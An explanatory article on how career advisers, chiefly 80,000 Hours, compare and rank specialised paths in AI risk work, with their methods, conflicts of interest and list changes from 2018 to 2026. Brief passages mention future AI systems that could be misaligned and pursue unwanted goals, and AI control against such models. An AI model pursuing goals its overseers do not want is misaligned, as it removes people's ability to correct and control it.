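# How Career Advisers Rank Specialised Paths in AI Risk Work

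## What are the specialised paths in AI risk work, and who compares them?

AI risk work is the effort, mostly in full-time jobs, to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. The people doing it include machine learning researchers, lawyers, security engineers, congressional staff, China analysts and press officers. Their daily work has little in common, so anyone who wants to join has to choose a specialised path, which is a line of work with its own skills, employers and entry routes.

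Several career advisers publish lists that put some paths above others. The best known is 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths*, which had more than 20 entries in June 2026, including some outside AI, such as nuclear weapons safety. Most of the lists came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them concluded that AI risk was among the most important problems they could work on.

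The advisers worry mainly about loss of control, extreme concentration of power, and misuse of AI. 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety technical research*, describes future systems that could be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people do not want, and that could carry out plans which leave humanity with less say over its own future. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in *Jobs that can help with the most important century* that AI could speed up science so much that a country a few months ahead would in effect hold technology hundreds of years ahead of everyone else's. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a post on model theft, begins with a hypothetical terrorist who gets hold of a powerful model without safeguards and uses it to make a biological weapon.

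Many people dispute the case for working on these risks. Some AI researchers think the loss-of-control scenarios are far-fetched, and some critics would rather see the effort go into harms that AI already causes. 80,000 Hours says it is uncertain too, and has published reasons it might be wrong. People also disagree about the dangers of existing models. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model, citing severe cybersecurity risks. 80,000 Hours reports in *AI security* that people, including Anthropic, still disagree about how dangerous the later public version was. Advisers take the risks as given when they compare paths, so a reader who thinks the risks are tiny could follow every step of a comparison and still have no reason to take any of the jobs.

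### The six paths

Technical AI safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended and test whether they do. The central part of the field, alignment research, concerns the aims that systems end up with. A typical job is research engineer at a developer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, building and running experiments on current models. Universities and nonprofits such as Redwood Research also hire. Research scientists mainly choose the questions and design the work, though in practice the two jobs overlap. Theoretical researchers prove theorems and build formal frameworks instead of running experiments. Their work includes agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are in an ideal agent.

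AI governance and policy is work on the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that steer AI development. One person might draft a bill for a US congressional committee, while another at a think tank such as RAND studies what tests a developer should have to run before releasing a model, the sort of question 80,000 Hours poses in *AI policy and strategy research*. *The US AI policy landscape* lists issues in one column and policy tools in another for readers to combine, so work on export controls for AI chips and work on research funding for military AI both count as policy jobs. 80,000 Hours argues in *AI policy in the US government* that putting a policy into practice is often harder than thinking of one. Technical governance uses technical expertise to design, test or enforce policy, for example by evaluating models or monitoring chips. A technical governance post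 advertised on the *Opportunities Board*, an effective altruism jobs site, offered $120,000 to $200,000 for analysing AI policies and standards and designing new ones.

AI security is information security applied to AI developers and their models. Zabel and Muehlhauser explain in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) that information security means keeping unauthorised people from reading or altering information. The most important information to protect is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights encode the model's core capabilities, according to RAND, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A typical job is security engineer at a leading AI company. Some people work in government instead, for example at the UK's AI Security Institute, or at start-ups that sell protection to the developers.

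The chips path focuses on compute, meaning the processing power used to train and run AI and the chips that supply it. Leading models need thousands of specialised chips. 80,000 Hours points out in *AI hardware* that governments can regulate these chips because they are physical, countable and produced by a concentrated supply chain. The most common job is researching how chip rules could work and what effects they would have, often at a Washington think tank such as the Center for a New American Security. There are also engineering jobs. For example, Lucid Computing, a San Francisco company, advertised on the *Opportunities Board* for a hardware engineer to help develop ways to verify what computation a chip has carried out.

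China-focused work aims to make AI development inside China safer, to improve understanding between Chinese and Western institutions, or both. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* lists jobs including safety research at a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, analysis at a think tank, and advice on what to translate and publish. Jobs based in China are hard to do well without strong Chinese language skills. Citizenship matters most in work close to the Chinese government and usually much less in work on coordination between China and the West.

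People in communications explain AI risk to lawmakers, journalists or the public and try to get them to act. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* gives examples ranging from a communications adviser, who turns research into messages for the press and legislators, to an organiser who recruits volunteers and plans protests. Advocacy groups such as Encode AI are typical employers. Journalists and authors belong on this path too, but 80,000 Hours' *Public communication* describes being a public intellectual, who writes books and columns and gives talks, as exceptionally competitive.

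The boundaries between paths are partly a matter of taste, and advisers draw them differently. 80,000 Hours' reviews of both technical research and security list Redwood Research as an employer, because it works on AI control, meaning ways to stop a model from doing harm even if the model is misaligned. Security people would recognise that as defence against an insider. Karnofsky's summary table has a row for information security but none for chips, China or communications. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of writing about hiring in the field, treats security as a kind of technical work. So when an adviser moves "policy" up or "technical research" down, it helps to know which jobs the adviser includes under that heading.

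The same lists also rank work that supports all six paths. Fieldbuilders bring people, training and organisations into AI safety by running courses, matching candidates with employers and advising donors. Operations staff keep organisations going, and grantmakers decide which projects to fund. These roles aren't tied to one technical or political subject, but they compete with the six paths for recruits.

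### The advisers

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people who want their careers to help with large global problems, and it currently focuses on AI. Its *Career guide* explains that the name refers to the length of a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It publishes career reviews, keeps a job board, produces a podcast and offers free one-to-one calls. An older statement of its plans, *What will 80,000 Hours provide and not provide*, gives its aim as filling the key skill gaps in the world's most pressing problems. On this account, 80,000 Hours starts from what a problem lacks and looks for people who could supply it, whereas a university careers office starts from the student and looks for a suitable job.

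80,000 Hours also works for employers. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that its headhunters draw on a database of more than 16,000 candidates, ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter, and have helped place more than 40 people since 2025. That is a small number of placements relative to the database, but staff who take requests from dozens of hiring managers every few months learn things about vacancies that outsiders can't easily see.

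Some of its reviews are written by people who work in the path they review. Erich Grunewald wrote the one on AI hardware as a contractor. IAPS says in *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance* that he was then a researcher at IAPS, a think tank with its own compute governance team, and that the article built on his work there. Readers therefore get first-hand knowledge from someone whose own career gave him a stake in the answer.

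Probably Good, another nonprofit adviser, helps people find work that does good and suits them, in many causes besides AI. Successif concentrates on professionals who want to move into AI risk work in mid-career or later. Heron specialises in information security careers, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service runs Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website for people who want to work on technology policy in the United States.

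BlueDot Impact and MATS both train people for AI risk work and study what employers want. One of BlueDot's courses, on the governance of frontier AI, takes six days full time and is for people seriously considering that work. BlueDot also interviewed employers for *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. It found that few candidates have five years of experience in AI safety, so organisations look for a strong record on similar projects elsewhere and evidence that the candidate cares about the problem.

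Many people enter AI safety work through fellowships, which are training placements of weeks or months, usually with a mentor. One of the best known is MATS, a research programme that places early-career researchers with mentors. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautions that such a prestigious programme may place its people better than most others do. The same review expects technical fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people in total were doing technical work on existential risks from AI. The two figures come from different people using different methods, and the first rests partly on unpublished work, but they suggest that advice about shortages can go out of date quickly.

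Funders also influence how these paths are compared. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives grants to organisations and individuals, so its funding choices help determine which jobs exist. Its staff also write career advice. Zabel and Muehlhauser worked there when they made their case for information security, though they wrote in a personal capacity. Coefficient Giving now runs an incubator, Navigators, for people who might found or lead security projects. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, also from a grantmaker, directs readers to employers and to funding for career changes.

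These organisations often rely on one another. 80,000 Hours recommends BlueDot's governance course and names MATS as a way into security. The *Opportunities Board* takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies on research by MATS and BlueDot and on an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board. If several of them agree that a path is short of people, they may be drawing on some of the same evidence.

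### Marginal value, personal fit and bottlenecks

Almost all of this advice relies on three ideas, which an amateur choir can illustrate. Suppose the choir has thirty sopranos and two tenors. The average soprano matters a great deal, because the sopranos carry most of the tunes and there would be no concert without them. But a thirty-first soprano would change almost nothing, while a third tenor might let the choir sing pieces it currently can't. Marginal value is the difference made by one more person, as opposed to the average value of those already there, and in this choir it is much higher for tenors.

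A bottleneck is whatever most limits what a whole group can do. Someone who would be bad at the work that relieves it will help more by doing work they excel at, even if many others already do that work. Advisers let personal fit, meaning how well someone would do in a path compared with others who could do it, override many other considerations. 80,000 Hours thinks that people who lead technical research probably have more impact in general than those who carry it out, but it expects fit to decide most of what a person achieves in either role. It recommends China-focused work and advocacy only to people who would be especially good at them.

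80,000 Hours used to call the careers in its top group "priority paths". In 2026 it uses "key bottleneck" for paths where it thinks a shortage of people most holds back progress. Six entries had that label in June 2026. Two of them, technical governance and US electoral politics, are within or next to governance and policy. The other four were fieldbuilding, grantmaking, scaling organisations and pandemic prevention. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes one such shortage, in which organisations with money and plans to grow struggle to find chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and recruiting leads.

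Technical research, security, chips, China and advocacy all stayed on the list without the label. Advisers can want more people in one path without thinking the others are useless. Once enough people have joined that path, one more will add very little, and by then another path may be short of people.

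## How do advisers decide that one path ranks above another?

80,000 Hours published a procedure for choosing a career in September 2018, in an article called *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*. The reader picks the two to four global problems that seem most pressing, identifies the key bottlenecks in each, and looks for careers that would relieve them. The reader then concentrates on the careers that fit best, makes rough numerical estimates of how much good the leading options would do, and starts to narrow them down. Anyone left without a suitable option goes back to the first step.

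Two advisers can agree about the problem and the procedure and still recommend different careers, because they disagree about what is holding progress back. Someone who chooses AI risk and decides that governments lack staff who understand machine learning will look at technical jobs in government. If she decides instead that what's missing is good ideas for making models safe, the same steps will lead her to research.

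80,000 Hours didn't expect most readers to enter one of its ten priority paths, which it described as extremely competitive. It also named five broad categories that it thought would give almost any graduate at least one good option: research, government and policy, work at effective nonprofits, using an unusual strength in a niche that needs it, and, failing all of those, earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate).

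*Which careers help the most people?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, still recommends choosing problems before paths. But 80,000 Hours has now done much of the first step itself, by shifting its strategy towards AI in 2025. One aim of that shift was to identify the key gaps in AI work, which is the second step of the 2018 procedure applied to a single problem.

### From a personal shortlist to a public list

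Advisers writing for a large audience can't ask each reader what they are good at, as they could on a call, so they have to take fit out of the comparison somehow. In March 2022 Benjamin Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, explained in a thread called *Which career paths are highest-impact?* how the organisation had made its latest top ten. Staff listed the most pressing problems and the bottlenecks in each, then looked for paths that would help and that at least 30 people could pursue. They ranked those paths by impact "assuming constant personal fit", meaning that they imagined someone who would be equally good at all of them. Todd warned that the ranking was sketchy and that a reader's own fit would usually matter more.

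80,000 Hours similarly warned on the careers page in September 2025 that the best openings in a lower-ranked path would often beat most of the openings in a higher-ranked one. By June 2026 it had replaced the numbered order with the key bottleneck label.

Todd (2022), in *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?*, breaks a career's impact into three factors: how pressing the problem is, how large a contribution the path allows, and personal fit. 80,000 Hours has treated the first of these most formally. It compares problems by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how little effort already goes in). Multiplied together, these give a rough estimate of the good that one more unit of effort would do:

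value of extra effort ≈ importance × tractability × neglectedness

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so an adviser can score each factor and add up the scores:

log(value) = log(importance) + log(tractability) + log(neglectedness)

If an adviser adds up scores in which each point stands for a tenfold difference, a two-point error on neglectedness makes the result wrong by a factor of a hundred. Older versions of the 80,000 Hours site gave problems numerical scores of roughly this kind, but the organisation later dropped them.

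### Who makes the final judgement

The reasons for dropping the scores came out in a 2023 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. A user called Vasco asked how 80,000 Hours produced its rankings. He wanted to know whether it combined individual people's ratings and, if so, whose ratings it used and how much weight each one got. He thought the answer mattered because so many people had found effective altruism through the organisation. In a 2022 survey of about 3,480 people in the movement, 58% said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved.

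Arden Koehler, then website director at 80,000 Hours, said that one "point person" decided the final ranking, without a vote. For career paths, that was Koehler. She privately asked staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, and also drew on continuing discussion inside the organisation. She said her own views could be expected to have an outsized influence, though she gave a lot of weight to other people's and wanted a list that 80,000 Hours could stand behind as an organisation. The formal point-person arrangement was new that year, but the process had worked in much the same way informally before.

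Koehler also started from the previous list, which reflected the earlier research and opinions of Todd and his colleagues Howie Lempel and Rob Wiblin. She treated it as a prior, meaning a starting belief that new evidence then shifts. This makes sense because a list that changed with every survey would be useless to someone planning a ten-year career. The drawback is that an early mistake can survive for years if nobody brings strong evidence against it.

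Koehler said the ranking sometimes changed because staff redid an old article and changed their minds. More often she adjusted the ranking first, after a survey, some feedback or an event in the world, and a new article might come later. So a path may move up the list before anyone has published an argument for the move.

Koehler said that the rough calculations behind the old scores hadn't really been driving anyone's views, and that the results suggested a precision 80,000 Hours didn't have. She contrasted its lists with the far more quantitative cost-effectiveness analyses of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The organisation's *Research process and principles* still gives much the same account. Staff try to model important factors because careers can differ in impact by orders of magnitude, but they don't follow the models blindly, and they have no formula for combining the opinions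 they collect.

Koehler also ranked paths lower, or left them out, if hardly anyone could follow them. Her examples were becoming a public intellectual and, at the extreme, becoming president of the United States. Another user objected that a 0.01% chance of the presidency might still be worth pursuing. Koehler agreed that it might, but said an article about it would take up space and readers' attention, and she preferred paths with goals that were achievable for "at least a healthy handful of readers".

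The list is partly a judgement about where one more person would do the most good and partly an editor's judgement about which advice enough readers can use. A path might be missing because it does little good or because very few people could do it, and a reader can't tell which from the list alone. It might also be missing because a broader path already covers it, which was part of the explanation given in a Forum exchange about one path that had disappeared from the list.

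The methods have sometimes been even more casual. For *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020), 80,000 Hours asked six advisers which paths people undervalued, and by default favoured any path that came up twice. This is a sensible way to collect ideas, but agreement between two of the six is weak evidence about the careers themselves.

### What the career reviews weigh

Koehler said she wanted the articles themselves to explain the reasoning. The same considerations recur across the career reviews: the value of the work, how few people do it, how many openings there are, how hard employers find it to hire, the risk of doing harm, what the skills are worth if the plan fails, and limits on who can enter. The review of grantmaking covers most of them.

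80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* begins with the amount of money involved. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety work in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, estimates that a new grantmaker on its AI team would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

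Those figures don't give the marginal value of a new grantmaker, which is very low if another funder would have backed the same projects. 80,000 Hours replies that good projects are easy to miss and that staff time often limits spending. Muehlhauser says that with one fewer grantmaker, the millions usually sit in an account for another year. The new hire should therefore get credit for the projects that start sooner and for any that would otherwise have died, but not for the whole sum. Catherine Brewer, a colleague of his, describes two researchers who left a major AI lab to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks their grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient Giving had moved more slowly. But 80,000 Hours also points out that some proposals are still looking for money because other funders had good reasons to refuse them.

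A path can be desperately short of people and still have no room for most of the readers who see it at the top of a list. 80,000 Hours expects the field to need dozens of new grantmakers. That is a serious shortage for such a small profession, but it's a tiny number of jobs for the readership of a popular careers site.

Hiring difficulty is awkward to weigh because it counts both for and against a path. Funders struggle to fill grantmaking jobs because they trust very few people to hand out millions of dollars. This makes a good hire valuable, but it also makes even entry-level jobs hard to get, so a typical applicant will probably be rejected.

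Someone who fails on a path, or later wants to leave it, needs skills that other employers value. 80,000 Hours warns that a grantmaker's experience may not count for much outside AI safety. Advisers also consider harm, since a grantmaker can fund something that makes things worse. 80,000 Hours warns more strongly about jobs at AI companies, which it thinks offer excellent career growth but carry a substantial risk of doing harm.

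Limits on who can take a job don't affect how good the work is, so a job could deserve first place on a list and still be closed to most of the list's readers. 80,000 Hours notes in a review of US government jobs that most require citizenship, many require a security clearance, and most require living in or near Washington or an agency's regional hub.

### A worked comparison

The example below shows how some of these considerations interact. **All of its numbers are invented**, and its two paths don't represent real ones.

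Suppose one extra hire does 100 units of good a year in path A and 40 in path B, after subtracting what the employer would have achieved with the next-best candidate. A typical reader who tries for a job has a 10% chance of getting one in path A and a 20% chance in path B. For now, assume that people who fail do no good. The expected value of trying is the chance of success multiplied by the value of succeeding, which is 10 for path A and 8 for path B, so path A ranks higher.

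Suppose path A goes to the top of a well-known list and many more people apply for the same number of jobs, so a typical applicant's chance falls from 10% to 5%. Trying for path A is now worth 5, and path B ranks higher even though the work in both paths is the same as before. The order flips once the chance in path A drops below 8%.

| Invented case | Trying for path A | Trying for path B | Better choice |
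|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reader at the start | 10% × 100 = 10 | 20% × 40 = 8 | A |
| Path A becomes crowded | 5% × 100 = 5 | 20% × 40 = 8 | B |
| Reader with ten years' experience in path B's work | 10% × 100 = 10 | 60% × 40 = 24 | B |
| Reader without the citizenship path A requires | 0% × 100 = 0 | 20% × 40 = 8 | B |

The last two rows use the original odds for everyone else. An adviser giving all readers the same advice would still be right to rank path A first, but both of these readers would have good reason to ignore that ranking. The experienced reader's expected impact is more than twice as high on path B, even though path A offers two and a half times the impact per hire.

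80,000 Hours' phrase about holding fit fixed is unclear here. If it means that the odds of getting a job are also equal, path A leads by 100 to 40. If the ranking uses typical odds, path A leads by only 10 to 8. Both are reasonable ways to rank, but a reader who mistakes one for the other could badly overestimate what she would gain by trying for the top path.

The assumption that failure is worthless is too harsh. Suppose that people who fail in either path find other useful work worth 20 units a year. Trying for path A is then worth 28 (10, plus 90% of 20), and trying for path B is worth 24 (8, plus 80% of 20). The chance of success in path A can now fall to 5% before the two paths are equal, so a decent fallback makes it more reasonable to try a path with a low chance of success. But if training for path A leaves people with such narrow skills that their fallback is worth only 10, path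 A drops to 19 and ranks below path B.

Advisers accept long odds in practice. In 2020, 80,000 Hours aimed its one-to-one calls mainly at people with at least a 5% chance of succeeding in a priority path or one close to it. Whether 5% is good enough depends on the other numbers, and someone who estimates their own chance at 5% could easily have a true chance of 2% or 10%. In the first version of this example, path A is worth a quarter as much as path B if the chance is 2%, but more than path B if it is 10%.

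### How far outsiders can check the method

Koehler said that 80,000 Hours doesn't publish its surveys, so readers can't see how many people answered, how much they disagreed or how far the point person departed from the majority. The published list would look the same whether nine advisers out of ten put a path first or they split evenly and Koehler broke the tie, though a reader should take the ranking more seriously in the first case.

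Vasco suggested using a formal method of aggregation, as forecasting groups often do, to see whether it gave a meaningfully different list. He conceded that he knew of no research comparing formal and informal methods when there are only a few forecasts to combine. He also asked whether Koehler had considered a weighted-factor model, in which advisers would score each path on the factors that actually drove their views and add up the weighted scores. Koehler wasn't sure. She said it might be worth trying with more research staff than the two they had at the time, but she doubted it should be a top priority and guessed that it would again look more precise than it was.

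Her worry about precision is fair for scores that claim to measure impact. It applies less to publishing the advisers' rankings, which could be presented as a record of opinion. A formula for combining the rankings would still require judgement. In another invented case, four advisers put path A first and path B second, while a fifth puts path B second and path A eleventh. Path B has the better average place, 2 against 3, but path A has the better median, 1 against 2. Somebody still has to choose between the average and the median, though readers would at least know that somebody had made that choice.

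80,000 Hours has since grown to 50 staff, and its web team has hired three new writer-researchers, according to its *Half-year update* (2026). So a lack of people is a weaker reason than it was for not running the experiment.

Another user, Guy, asked how 80,000 Hours weighed advisers' expertise in a subject against shared values. Vasco added that all six advisers named on its website had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Koehler replied that there were many more advisers than those six. She said an adviser would ideally have both the expertise and the values, but the usual obstacle was finding credible experts who would give their time, and people who shared the organisation's values tended to be keener to help. For an article on becoming a software engineer, she said she cared about software credentials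 and not much about values.

That answer works well for facts about a job but less well for a ranking. An adviser has to judge how much a policy job matters compared with a research job, and values and general beliefs about AI affect every step. 80,000 Hours says it surveys experts and generalists "who share our values" about its top paths. It admits that this shared worldview could be a source of bias, and that it would probably have trouble finding out if the worldview were deeply mistaken.

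People who specialise in a subject usually think that subject is important, so 80,000 Hours filters their opinions through its own judgement and talks to generalists with some distance from the field. This should keep a security engineer's preference for security, for example, from deciding the ranking. But it also gives more influence to 80,000 Hours and these generalists, whose shared assumptions are a separate source of bias.

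A university teacher in the same thread was reluctant to send students to 80,000 Hours if they weren't longtermists, and wondered whether its advice relied on inflated estimates of what one career could do for the distant future. Koehler replied that staff had discussed these criticisms. She accepted that reducing existential risk probably didn't have "astronomical" value, but still thought it very valuable. This dispute matters a great deal to someone choosing between AI and global health, but less to someone choosing between AI policy and AI security, since both aim at the same risks. For that second choice, the concern is that advisers might all be wrong about the same things, such as how soon dangerous systems will arrive or how much governments will do about them.

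In *Our donors*, 80,000 Hours reports having received about £45 million in donations by January 2026. More than £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, so a single donor has supplied at least 44% of the total. The next largest donor listed, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million. 80,000 Hours says it has taken no corporate donations in exchange for promotion. It is now a separate legal entity preparing for its first audit as one, but it would be in financial trouble if its main funder stopped giving.

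Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of AI safety. It produces research that 80,000 Hours often draws on, and it hires through the 80,000 Hours job board, where its entry has a disclaimer about the relationship. These ties can affect a ranking without anyone applying pressure. If a funder decides that a kind of work matters, it pays organisations to do it, and they advertise jobs. Advisers then hear from employers who can't find enough people. The shortage is real, but it results from the funder's judgement, so it isn't independent evidence that the judgement was right.

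Grantmaking is the most delicate path to rank because 80,000 Hours calls it a key bottleneck while its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the employers looking for grantmakers. 80,000 Hours discloses at the top of its review that the author used to work at Coefficient Giving and interviewed its staff. Reports of a shortage come largely from funders, who know their own workload best but would also benefit from more applicants. Wary readers can at least check how many grantmaking jobs are open, what they require and how long they stay unfilled.

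## How have the published lists changed since 2018?

In 2018, 80,000 Hours listed AI policy first and technical research second. By March 2022 it had swapped them, and in August 2024 it swapped them back. The lower ranks changed more. Security and chips weren't on the 2018 list, but by April 2024 they ranked fourth and fifth, ahead of China-focused work.

The table shows where each of the six paths stood. Positions up to September 2025 count every entry on the list, including work outside AI such as biosecurity. The November 2026 positions count only the AI section of the website's menu. A dash means that 80,000 Hours announced changes to other paths without saying where that path stood.

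| Date | Technical research | Governance and policy | Security | Chips | China | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 2nd | 1st | Absent | Absent | 8th | Absent |
| Mid-2020 | Priority path | Priority path | Idea outside the list | Idea outside the list | Priority path | Ideas outside the list |
| March 2022 | 1st | Below technical research | – | – | Narrowed to AI | – |
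| December 2023 | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Absent |
| April 2024 (menu) | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 5th | 7th | Journalism, in a lower group |
| August 2024 | 2nd | 1st | – | – | – | – |
| September 2025 | 2nd | 1st | 4th | 5th | 6th | Unranked group |
| June 2026 | No label | Key bottleneck for technical governance and US electoral politics, no label for the rest | No label | No label | No label | No label |
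| November 2026 (menu) | 2nd | 1st | 4th | 5th | 6th | Advocacy 8th |

### 2018 to 2022

80,000 Hours introduced its ten priority paths in September 2018 as careers it was "especially excited about". Grantmaking was third on the list, after AI policy and technical research, and China specialists were eighth. 80,000 Hours didn't call the order a ranking in the announcement, so readers couldn't tell whether it considered decision-making psychology, which was listed last, the weakest of the ten.

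In mid-2020, 80,000 Hours published a second list on the Effective Altruism Forum, covering ideas outside its priority paths. The list included security, chips, journalism, becoming a public intellectual, and communications jobs inside leading AI labs. These ideas had missed the main list for different reasons. 80,000 Hours thought security might be as promising for many people as the priority paths, but it hadn't investigated the work much, and it had hardly looked into chips either. It had a clearer opinion of journalism and public intellectual work, which it thought could do a lot of good but would suit only a few people.

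By March 2022, 80,000 Hours openly called its order a ranking. It moved technical research above AI policy because demand for engineers seemed to have risen. It also replaced the broad China specialist path in its top ten with a narrower one on AI safety and governance in China. Chartable, a podcast directory, dates the review of the new path to February 2022. The broad path dropped into a group of about 25 that 80,000 Hours "sometimes recommended". A China analyst working on trade or climate, who had been on a priority path in 2018, no longer was.

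### 2023 to 2025

80,000 Hours added information security to its priority paths in 2023. In *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, it ranked the field among the highest-impact careers it had researched, partly because AI labs said these jobs were hard to fill.

It's harder to say exactly when chips joined. The 80,000 Hours archive lists the hardware review as "updated" in October 2021 but "first published" in September 2023, so there was probably a short version first and a full review two years later. The best evidence for when chips reached the top group is a prediction market, *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact* (2024). Its creator noted that the careers page had listed the same 11 priority paths, including chips, from December 2023 to 23 August 2024. This is a weak source, but the creator had a reason to look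 carefully because other users were betting on what the page would say later.

In April 2024, the 80,000 Hours website menu listed technical research first and governance second. 80,000 Hours reversed the order at the end of August, a few days after the market creator's note. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gave nine reasons for the change, including a growing number of policy jobs and growing interest in technical governance. It also warned that the boundary between the two fields was blurry, and that technical research would still "easily be many people's best option".

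Someone who started a five-year machine learning PhD in autumn 2018 would have seen technical research ranked second when they began, first when they finished, and second again a year later. These changes would not have been a good reason to quit, because a ranking doesn't show how big the gap is between first and second place. If 80,000 Hours thought the two paths were nearly equal, a small change of opinion would have been enough to swap them.

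As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours' *The highest-impact career paths our research has identified so far* still ranked paths, with governance, technical research, biosecurity, security and chips in the first five places, in that order. China had risen from seventh on the April 2024 menu to sixth, and grantmaking had also gained a place. Both moved up because building the effective altruism community had fallen from sixth to eighth, so their rise doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had learned anything new about them.

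Communications remained unranked. 80,000 Hours listed communications with earning to give, research management and software engineering in a second, deliberately unranked group of careers that it thought could be high-impact for the right person.

### The two groups of June 2026

In June 2026 the 80,000 Hours careers page listed 24 paths in two groups, six labelled "key bottleneck" and 18 with no label. Each group was in alphabetical order, except that paths whose reviews were still "coming soon" went at the end.

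"AI hardware" was at the top of the second group because the group was in alphabetical order, and "AI security" was at the very bottom because its review was unfinished. A reader who assumed that the page was still ranked would have thought that AI hardware had overtaken technical research and that AI security had fallen from fourth place to last.

The new label is also based on shortages of people, whereas the old ranking was based on impact. Technical research went from second place to having no label. This could mean that 80,000 Hours had become less enthusiastic about it or only that other paths had larger shortages, and the page doesn't show which.

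Governance and policy had been a single path in the ranking, but by June 2026 there were separate entries for technical governance, policy and strategy research, and policy work in the US government. Only technical governance had the label. Congressional staffing and US electoral politics also had their own entries, and electoral politics was also a key bottleneck. 80,000 Hours was now treating different policy jobs differently, so governance as a whole can't be said to have gone up or down. Communications had three entries, for AI safety advocacy, journalism and public thought leadership, none with the label.

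A bottleneck can also disappear. In 2022, 80,000 Hours added founding new projects to its top ten because it thought the key bottleneck was a lack of people to start them, now that more funding was available. By April 2024 founding was back outside the top group, and in June 2026 it had no label. People who spent those years preparing to start an organisation might still have been right to do so, but they could not be sure the shortage would last.

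### Menus, labels and advice

Several dates in the table come from the website's menu, which is a poor substitute for the careers page. The menu's order and contents may depend on which articles are ready, how much room there is, or what a web designer thinks people will click on.

Grantmaking is the clearest case. It was seventh in the September 2025 ranking and a key bottleneck in June 2026, but 80,000 Hours left it off its June 2026 menu. This may be because the grantmaking review was due to be updated soon, according to the careers page. By November it was back on the menu under a new title, "Grantmaking for AI safety". Someone who read only the June menu could have concluded that 80,000 Hours had lost interest in grantmaking, when it actually wanted more people to do it.

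New reviews can explain other changes. 80,000 Hours published its review of AI safety fieldbuilding on 9 April 2026, and the path was not on its menu in January but was there in April. The April 2024 menu had ten top paths, while the count in the prediction market was 11 for the careers page around the same time, and the path missing from the menu was nuclear weapons safety.

The November 2026 menu of 80,000 Hours is the latest evidence on the order of the six paths. Governance was still first and technical research second, with security, chips and China in the same order as in 2025. Staff may still have agreed with the old ranking, or nobody may have seen a need to rearrange the menu. Technical governance had no entry of its own. The menu also leaves out the bottleneck labels, so it doesn't show whether 80,000 Hours had changed any of them since June.

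Some changes affected only a review's title. 80,000 Hours shortened *Expert in AI hardware* to *AI hardware* but kept its advice word for word. Both versions say that using hardware skills in governance work could be the most impactful option for the right person, but that becoming an expert is hard and wouldn't suit most people.

The security path's new title matters more because it is narrower. The path used to be called "Information security in high-impact areas", and 80,000 Hours' 2023 case for it covered biology labs as well as AI companies, since a thief might steal instructions for making a dangerous virus. By June 2026 it was called "AI security", and its one-line description was about hardening systems and preventing the theft of models. The link still led to the old general review, though, so for a while readers found the broader advice under the narrower title.

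Technical governance similarly went without its own review for several months. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours labelled it a key bottleneck, meaning that the field was short of technical governance specialists, but the site had only a general profile of AI governance and no full explanation of the shortage. By November, it offered separate reviews of technical governance, AI security and AI policy in the US government.

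### Todd's book and Karnofsky's list

Benjamin Todd's new edition of the 80,000 Hours career guide came out on 26 May 2026, a few weeks before the two-group page. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast from the same day, the host described the book as fully rewritten for the current state of AI. 80,000 Hours says it updated the book's core ideas and added two chapters on AI, one about the job market and one about why AI is the most pressing issue facing society. Those chapters should help someone decide whether to work on AI at all, but neither is about how security compares with policy, or chips with research.

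The book also isn't an independent check on the lists, because the 80,000 Hours web team helped Todd write it. The podcast host praised the organisation for taking pandemics and AI seriously years before most people did. That is a good reason to listen to its views about problems, but it's weaker evidence about paths, since an organisation can notice a problem early and still be wrong about which jobs would help most.

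Holden Karnofsky's *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (February 2023) lists technical research and engineering first, followed by information security, other jobs at AI companies, government and think tanks, and politics. Karnofsky didn't say that the order was a ranking, and he expected his picture to change a lot from year to year. He found it plausible that one more good person would help as much in security as in alignment research, and he thought security was easier to enter because newcomers could learn from the many security experts outside AI.

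His summary table has no row for China or communications, but he discussed both. Understanding AI in other countries, which would cover much China-focused work, is part of government and think tank work. Communications is mostly something people can do alongside another job, by talking to friends and colleagues or posting on social media. He didn't argue that chips or China mattered less than the jobs he named, so the lack of headings for them is weak evidence of how he would have ranked them.

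His support for security is some evidence in its favour, but it shouldn't count as fully independent. He has a link to 80,000 Hours' main funder, and his article sends readers to 80,000 Hours for career help. It also cites an 80,000 Hours report on security and an earlier post by two of his colleagues.

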